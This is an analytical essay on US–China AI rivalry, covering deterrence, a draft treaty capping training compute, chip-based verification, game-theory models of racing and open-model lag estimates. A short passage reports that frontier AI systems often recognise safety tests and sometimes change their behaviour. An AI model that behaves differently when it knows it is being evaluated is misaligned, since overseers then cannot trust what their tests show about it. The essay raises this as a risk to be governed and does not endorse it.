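Many American security specialists want a more ordinary kind of deterrence, aimed at saboteurs and thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the most important tasks in protecting AI, and put first a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Some of the report's contributors work for Irregular, a security company that could profit from several of the recommendations, but a government deterrence policy is less obviously good for the company's business than more security audits would be.

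Such a policy would have to treat theft and sabotage differently. States routinely steal secrets from each other, and a threat of military action over a copied model would be hard to believe. Sanctions or criminal charges are more credible, though they haven't stopped industrial espionage. Destroying a data centre is closer to an armed attack, so a stronger threat would make sense. Wildeford and Delaney describe the extreme version, in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its laboratories and hides its progress. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which would worry Beijing.

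A more modest declaration could promise a response to attacks on American AI while adopting Mazarr's pledge not to attack Chinese AI first. These promises are compatible with each other, but neither is compatible with MAIM, under which Washington would have to accept that China might justifiably sabotage an American company.

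## The case for a binding limit on frontier AI

Supporters of a binding limit go further than advocates of talks or deterrence, arguing that nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. Winning the race is worthless if the winner can't control what it has built, and a runaway American system would endanger people in Beijing as much as a Chinese one would. Both governments would therefore have a selfish reason to accept an enforceable cap on AI development, or a complete halt, if each could verify the other's compliance. A cap would also set an agreed, measurable red line, which MAIM lacks.

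### Would winning be worth anything?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* sets out three dangers for a country that races: it could lose, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of its own AI. A race makes loss of control more likely because safety work takes time, and a developer who skips it may finish first. Safety tests are also becoming less reliable because frontier systems can often recognise them and sometimes change their behaviour.

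Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if AI came to outperform people at every task.

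These figures fit the claim that no prize justifies a one in ten chance of killing everyone. They don't show that winning would be worthless, because a government with a 90% chance of keeping control might still want the prize. Scher and colleagues point out that governments regulate nuclear power strictly to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

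Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without estimating the risk. They accept, for the sake of argument, the premise of those who favour racing, that superintelligence would overwhelm even a nuclear power. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably also have to improve very fast to stay ahead of rivals, which would leave engineers less time to adapt their methods of control. The winner is therefore most likely to lose control under the same conditions that make winning most valuable.

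This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on that premise. It has little force against officials who want a gradual economic lead, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue one without racing to superintelligence.

They also explain why a government might build a dangerous AI anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. But if inspections, even imperfect ones, convinced it that the chance of China building one had fallen to 5%, the same reasoning would favour waiting. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel,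 Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Why promises to slow down are different

Many proposals for a slowdown are much weaker than a treaty. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest training runs for six months, but no major laboratory did. In July 2026 employees of AI companies appealed for a slower pace in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

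Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Of the three steps, only global cooperation would need China's agreement. Four months earlier, Anthropic had wanted to lock in an American lead over China, so the company sees slowing down and staying ahead as compatible.

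Voluntary measures can start at once and don't need a foreign government's consent. But a company can drop its promise when a competitor catches up, and an American promise doesn't restrain Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. So they want a treaty that the two powers lead and every other country eventually joins.

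### What the MIRI draft would ban

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty, with commentary on each article. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while adjusting a model's weights. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Companies could keep using existing models but couldn't retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

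The draft's cap is low enough that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the computation allowed. Scher and colleagues set the cap below existing models because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Exceptions could cover narrower systems, such as self-driving cars and medical software.

A second limit applies to chips. The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic estimate is that a cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

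The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving control problems and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as mass unemployment.

The draft would normally let members sell AI chips to each other, which is valuable to Beijing because it would undo much of the American export controls. But sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, so Washington could keep blocking them and China might never build an industry to match TSMC. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. A Chinese negotiator might see this as a permanent ceiling on a young industry, with American companies keeping the larger stock of chips and the better existing models.

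An American negotiator would have different objections. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the American lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and could expose secrets to foreign inspectors. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and centralise computing, but they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny because a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

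### How inspectors would check

Verification would start at the factory, where chips are easiest to count. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory that goes with them. Inspectors could record each AI chip when the factory finishes it and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. They would have to do the same at China's chip plants.

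Taiwan complicates this, because Beijing doesn't accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Inspectors would then have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Governments could order owners to register them, then check the registers against sales records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips would be missing from many of these records. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so the most detailed evidence on verification here comes from people who want a halt.

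Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres in satellite images and power supply records. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find a site of that size, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Police and tax officials could find many of the smaller sites, but only if their government wanted them to.

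Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange large amounts of data at high speed, more than they need to when answering customers' questions. Inspectors could therefore measure power use, heat and network traffic, or limit the speed of the connections between chips. They could also rerun a sample of the work the owner had declared and see whether the results matched. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

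Chips could eventually report their own location. A trusted computer would send a chip a message, and the chip would return a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Barnett wants chips to stop working unless they pass such checks, because an owner could otherwise turn the checks off and move the chips in secret. Scher and colleagues had seen little progress by late 2025 on on-chip controls that could resist a determined government, and they expect these to take another two to five years. Until then, their plan needs inspectors with continuous access to the sites.

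The last source of evidence is people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to the work they want to ban, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Inspectors could interview them, and the draft would protect and reward whistleblowers. These protections would mean little to an engineer who reported a secret military project, because the government running it would also be responsible for the engineer's safety.

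Military sites are the hardest places to verify a limit. Inspectors who see enough to rule out a banned training run may also see how an army uses AI, and a government might prefer an arms race to that exposure. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. They suggest keeping the project's training chips away from the chips that run military systems.

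Separating sites is sensible, but the rest of the claim looks doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to general-purpose models and train stronger ones as the next step towards AGI, so the dangerous project and the commercial product may be the same thing. If so, inspectors would be examining some of the most valuable trade secrets in the economy.

### Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap

An illustrative calculation, not taken from any of the published proposals, shows how much time inspectors would have. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need roughly 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level above which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report their training runs.

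Inspectors would therefore have most of a year to find a secret site of this size before it finished a model on that scale. But the same site would exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ in about three days. Inspectors could not count on catching the violation in that time, so enforcing the low cap depends on finding the chips beforehand.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. The table applies both rates to the hypothetical 290-day training run and shows how many chips would train an equally capable model in the same time.

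| Years of further progress | Chips needed if computation falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | about 3,300 | about 170 |
| 2 | about 1,100 | about 3 |
| 4 | about 120 | fewer than 1 |

The smallest numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because each chip also needs enough memory for its share of the model. Even so, at the slower rate, the site needed for a secret project would shrink within four years from one that spies could probably find to one they might well miss. The cap on training has the same weakness. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁴ after about four years at the slower rate, or a little over one year at the faster rate, and the draft would then allow it.

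Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

For these reasons the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. It lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the caps immediately, but the council must confirm the change within thirty days. If the ban cut the yearly gain from threefold to one and a half times, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take about eleven years instead of four.

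Research is much harder to police than chips because satellites can't detect a new idea. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they would rather not do it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more sceptical that limits can last, since better algorithms would probably let someone eventually build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. It recommends that the two countries share AI safety research instead, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

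A cap on frontier AI is compatible with sharing safety research, and that research needs time. A cap that lasted only ten years could still be extremely useful if researchers used the time well. Sharing research without a cap requires less trust, but it leaves companies free to build superintelligence before the research is finished.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided in a few years that they had to. He lists fifteen ways they might lose that ability, in four groups: they might lose track of the chips, better methods might make the caps useless, someone might train a dangerous model, or politics might rule out an agreement. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model.

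Training a dangerous model would make a limit harder to enforce, even if the developer never released the model. A small cluster can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train, and ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines. A company could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters everywhere, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

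Nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or reliably measure whether a model could speed up the creation of a dangerous successor. Barnett therefore recommends inexpensive steps now. Governments would locate existing chips, require location checks in new ones and keep chip production concentrated. They would also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that the chips stay in large data centres.

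This proposal is more modest than a halt, and a government that rejects the argument about extinction could still accept much of it. But it would disadvantage China, because keeping chip production concentrated means keeping advanced equipment from newcomers, and China is the most important of them. Beijing would have trouble distinguishing this policy from current American export controls.

### What the two governments have refused

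Neither government wants a cap. On 19 November 2026, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He called AI "almost completely good" but accepted that its "bad elements" needed careful management. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk".

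In September, Beijing rejected calls to slow down, but it doesn't share Trump's objection to international rules. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set such rules, as reported in Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In the summer of 2026, he called for more laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control. None of these proposals would require Chinese companies to stop training stronger models.

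The objections are therefore different. Trump dislikes international control, while Beijing dislikes slowing down, and a binding cap would require both.

Supporters of a cap don't deny any of this. Scher and colleagues write that the political will doesn't exist yet, and Katzke and Futerman consider its absence a bigger obstacle than verification. They reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks today's leaders might do the same if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

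This reply assumes that leaders refuse because they are badly informed. Some may understand the argument and still think the risk is small, as some experts do. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because both superpowers had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a prediction. An AI disaster might persuade governments, but by then the dangerous model would exist, and verification would be much harder than it is now.

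Scher and colleagues would therefore start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits later. Barnett suggests that the two countries tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. These exchanges would fit the dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026, and neither would have to accept a cap. But disclosing data centre locations would also give each side a list of targets in the other country, which a government that took MAIM seriously might be reluctant to provide.

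## Does racing pay? Models and crisis exercises

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a cap on frontier AI. Whether that makes sense depends on what each would gain by winning, what it would lose by coming second, and how likely a race is to end in disaster. People who want an American lead, managed rivalry, a threat of sabotage or a binding limit judge these differently, so they can all reason correctly and still recommend different policies.

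### A game with two thresholds

The following illustrative game uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any published model. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth +10 and losing −10. If only one country races, it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected payoff from the contest is 0. If both hold back, each gets 0. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that subtracts 100 from each country's payoff, whoever wins. Its probability is d1 if only one country races and d2 if both do.

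If China holds back, the United States gets 0 if it also holds back and 10 − 100 × d1 if it races, so racing is the better choice only if d1 is under 10%.

If China races, the United States gets −10 − 100 × d1 by holding back and −100 × d2 by racing, so racing is the better choice only if d2 − d1 is under 10 percentage points. China's project is dangerous whatever Washington does, so Washington has to consider only how much danger it would add by racing too.

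The same thresholds apply to China. Four pairs of probabilities give four different games:

| d1, d2 | Both hold back | Lone racer | Lone racer's rival | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5% | 0 | +8 | −12 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5%, 20% | 0 | +5 | −15 | −20 | Chicken |
| 12%, 15% | 0 | −2 | −22 | −15 | Assurance game |
| 12%, 30% | 0 | −2 | −22 | −30 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

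In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each scores −5 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. A treaty would need penalties large enough to make cheating worse for a country than complying.

In a game of chicken, each country wants to be the only one racing, but the worst outcome is for both to race. Each therefore has a reason to announce that it will never slow down, in the hope that the other will. If both announce this and mean it, they both race and get −20.

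In the assurance game, which has the structure of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each country prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. With these numbers, it has to be at least 78% sure that the other will show restraint. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same point qualitatively, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that wouldn't require the two governments to trust each other.

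If the risk is 12% with one project and 30% with two, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because the 18 points of risk added by a second project would be worse than losing.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In this game, restraint is unconditionally rational only at 12% and 30%. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, disagrees. He said in September 2026 that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify its promises (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). If he is right, the United States should race at 12% and 15%, but still not at 12% and 30%.

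The stakes matter as much as the probabilities. Supporters of managed rivalry tend to doubt that a lead of months is worth much. If winning were valued at only +2 and losing at −2, both thresholds would fall from 10 points to 2. Supporters of a binding limit think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing to China. If a catastrophe were valued at −1,000, the thresholds would fall from 10 points to 1. Advocates of an American lead usually think the prize is large and the danger small, and both beliefs favour racing. MAIM would make the racer less likely to get the prize.

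Even the value of 0 for mutual restraint is open to dispute. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments could miscalculate. If so, faster development might be more stable. If a long wait made mutual restraint worth −3, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice up to a risk of 13% instead of 10%. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster.

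### RAND's model of the AGI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from RAND, describes a similar game. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating with less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a benefit, A. The other receives a smaller benefit, B, from using the technology later. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c, when AGI arrives.

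Two countries at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and its expected reward from 60 to 84, before subtracting the shared cost. If that cost is below 24, both countries accelerate. If it is above 24, they are in a coordination game, where joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable but joint caution leaves both countries better off.

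Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral. They don't estimate A, B, x or c, so they don't claim to know which game the two countries are playing. They conclude that cooperation becomes possible if both governments come to believe the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and each can check what the other is doing.

However, the model favours racing by assuming that one country's acceleration brings all of the shared harm and a second country's adds none. In the illustrative game, this would make d1 equal to d2, so joining a race would always be better than holding back, and neither chicken nor unconditional restraint could occur. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. It seems quite likely that two would be more dangerous, because a developer with a rival close behind has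 more reason to skip a test.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in each one, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. In the same example, a shared cost of 14 leaves a temptation of 10 to accelerate. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating against a cautious rival. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. An agreement should therefore be easier to sustain while both governments think AGI is distant.

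Abraham and colleagues offer another route to cooperation, called a grim trigger, in which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both race for good. This works if AGI is far enough away, joint caution earns more than joint racing in the meantime, and each country can detect the other's cheating. It isn't obvious that caution would earn more, since customers tend to pay for the strongest model.

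The model also assumes that both countries have the same information, payoffs and beliefs about the danger, that their governments decide how fast companies work, and that the follower never gains by waiting and copying. None of these assumptions describes the United States and China very well, though changing them wouldn't always strengthen the case for restraint.

In Root's game, the two countries can sabotage each other. When they play a single round, both do, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeated play makes the competition worse, whereas in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, repetition can help. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's game only after he adds catastrophic risks that accumulate over time.

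### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel and colleagues test the claim that no self-interested country would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0, if the winner takes everything, and 1, if winning brings no advantage. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case each state loses C. A state that pauses progresses more slowly, but if it wins, its AI is perfectly safe.

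For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, its formulas give two thresholds for C. If the rival pauses, a state is better off pausing when losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only when losing control is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. The overall risk of losing control is about 12% with one racer and 15% with two, almost the same as in the assurance game above.

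The thresholds also depend on how reliably speed wins the race. When Roussel and colleagues double the technological uncertainty, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less certain to win.

A lead makes agreement harder to reach. Suppose the United States would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. It would then pause even against a racing China once C exceeded about 1.4, but China would pause alongside the United States only if C exceeded about 3.6. Between those values, the United States pauses and China races to overtake it, which the paper calls Subversion. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a wide lead leaves room for caution, but the same lead gives the other side more reason to cut corners. A treaty would have to offer the weaker country something to offset this.

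In the model, if both states observe a moratorium, one of them still develops superintelligence, but later and safely. This is closer to a successful temporary pause than to the halt of several decades that some draft treaties propose. A long halt would deny both countries superintelligence, and Roussel and colleagues don't calculate whether either would accept that.

The 15% figure is also shaky. It rests partly on the survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues also cite. The researchers' answers concern advanced AI in general, not the difference between racing and pausing. Setting the risk after a pause at zero makes restraint look better than it probably would be, since researchers could take years and still get something wrong.

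Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, Biden's 2023 order on AI and the declaration from that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. China signed the declaration, but most of the other evidence is Western, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues accept that treating a country as one rational actor hides the effect of elections, which can reward a president for short-term gains. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

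### What people do in the exercises

Modellers assume how a government weighs danger against advantage. In crisis exercises, researchers can watch people argue about this trade-off, although the participants are usually advisers and experts playing a part.

Predd and colleagues ran RAND's *Two Moonshots* scenario six times. Participants advised the American president in a discussion led by a facilitator playing the national security adviser. The scenario opened with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support. *Viral Uplift*, an exercise from the same series, had 119 participants over ten runs.

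The disagreement over payoffs also appeared among participants who had received the same briefing. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an entente with Beijing.

Participants also had trouble deciding what to believe. The Chinese programme might have been unable to meet its deadline, and the American company had an interest in exaggerating. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly and to tell whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. In the meantime, they often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggestions, such as giving companies access to classified data, would be difficult to reverse if the claims turned out to be wrong.

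The design does not show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused some participants to favour an aggressive response. People who already distrusted China may have been quicker to accept that AGI would be decisive. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign participants different briefings and compare their recommendations.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a newer game for studying when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI industries, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they don't yet show how likely such attacks are.

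In another game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Burdette and Demelash consider such an attack less likely than one by a leader trying to keep its monopoly. The game's developers also found that companies often stress safety when talking to governments but give it low priority internally. A model with only two national players leaves out cases where a government thinks it has chosen caution while its companies carry on racing.

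Role-play is a good way to find practical gaps. If experienced officials in an exercise can't agree on who should verify a company's claim to have built AGI, the officials facing a real crisis will probably struggle too. Role-play can also reveal options nobody had considered and arguments that change people's minds.

The exercise can't show how often real leaders would choose war. Six runs are far too few, and more runs of the same script wouldn't help much, because players know that nobody will die. They also have only hours to absorb a situation that a president might have followed for years, and they don't have to satisfy voters or party rivals. Americans playing Chinese leaders also have to guess what those leaders want.

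A game's results can also depend heavily on its script. In RAND's Societal Warfare games, seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The designers wrote that escalation into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of Chinese intentions. Players' difficulty in working out who was responsible is more informative, because the designers didn't script it.

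### Is China racing for AGI?

Trump and many of his advisers justify speed by pointing to China. In the illustrative game, the United States would race at 2% and 5% whatever China did. At 12% and 15%, it should race only if China is racing, but if each country wrongly believed that the other was racing, both would get −15 instead of 0.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argues that the US–China race is largely rhetoric and that the contest to build AGI is mainly between American companies.

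Official Chinese policy gives him some support. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI+" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are targets for using AI, and a country could meet them without the world's strongest model. The Associated Press likewise describes American companies as chasing the frontier and China as seeking wide adoption of cheaper, open models.

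If that is Beijing's main goal, the payoffs in the RAND model are wrong for China. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for future work. A country that gains mostly from using AI loses less by coming second. If B were 80 instead of 20 in the earlier example, accelerating alone would be worth 6 to China, compared with 24 to the United States. China would then have much less reason to race, unless it expected the United States to deny it access to the technology.

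Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Such statements can attract investors and researchers in both China and California, and Alibaba also earns money from ordinary cloud computing. But the statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that only Americans want AGI.

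There is also some evidence of interest among China's top leaders. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting who could use them. That would be an odd policy for a government interested only in adoption. But it could be defensive, since MacCarthy says Chinese leaders fear that the United States would use these models to attack their networks.

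The focus on adoption might also reflect a shortage of chips. A country that can't train the largest models has good reason to get more out of smaller ones, whatever it would do with unlimited compute. The two aims can also support each other, since customers of current models help pay for future ones.

Beijing's view of the danger matters as well as its ambition. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan's observation that China seems to be taking AI risks more seriously. He points to updated guidance from an important technical committee, which publicly assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models. If China's leaders share the committee's concern, they may see a higher d1 than Washington assumes, although they have still rejected calls to slow down.

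On balance, public evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese state, but less so his view of Chinese companies. Several companies want to build AGI, while the government wants to stay close to the frontier and seems to care at least as much about putting AI to use. There is no good public evidence of a state programme like the one in Two Moonshots. A secret programme is possible but would need a great many scarce chips.

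China's choice may also depend on what the United States does. If Washington justified a crash programme by pointing to a Chinese one that didn't exist, Beijing could respond by starting its own.

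## Can a lead be kept? Chips, theft, copying and open release

The payoff from racing depends partly on how long the winner would stay ahead. Chinese companies can catch up by getting American chips, stealing weights or designs, and training on American models' answers. When they publish the models they build, criminals and third countries catch up too. Washington has worked hard to keep chips from reaching China but has done much less about open release.

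### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most public estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

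In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), with older closed models on hacking ability alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated break-in to a company network, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests, and nobody was defending the network.

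The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed the model about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were unpublished, so developers couldn't have trained for those. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

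The newsletter Interconnects criticises CAISI's method too, objecting that both CAISI and Epoch AI test coding with a simple setup and a fixed budget, without the tools that developers train their models to use. A skilled user might get considerably better results from either kind of model.

Later results haven't settled the question. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model from December, and as well on cyber tasks as one from February. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

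| Tester and date | Open models compared | Abilities tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6–7 months |

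The gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the best open models but also sell closed ones, and American companies publish some weaker open models. Still, in Epoch AI's data from May, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so open models are a reasonable stand-in for China's best released models. Unreleased models are harder to compare. If American laboratories hold back stronger systems than Chinese laboratories do, the real lead is longer than it appears from these figures.

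### A lag in months is not a lag in power

A four-month lag means that four months ago, American companies already had a model as good as China's current best. It doesn't show how much better the best American model is now. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracks the gap using an index on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched an American model released 3.4 months before GLM-5.2, but by the time GLM-5.2 came out, another American model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

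CAISI's results give a rough idea of how much ability the eight-month lead represents. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro a score of 800. Each 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 40% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves only 5% of the time. Both would nearly always succeed on easy tasks, where the lead would make no practical difference. In one mathematics contest, both models scored 96%.

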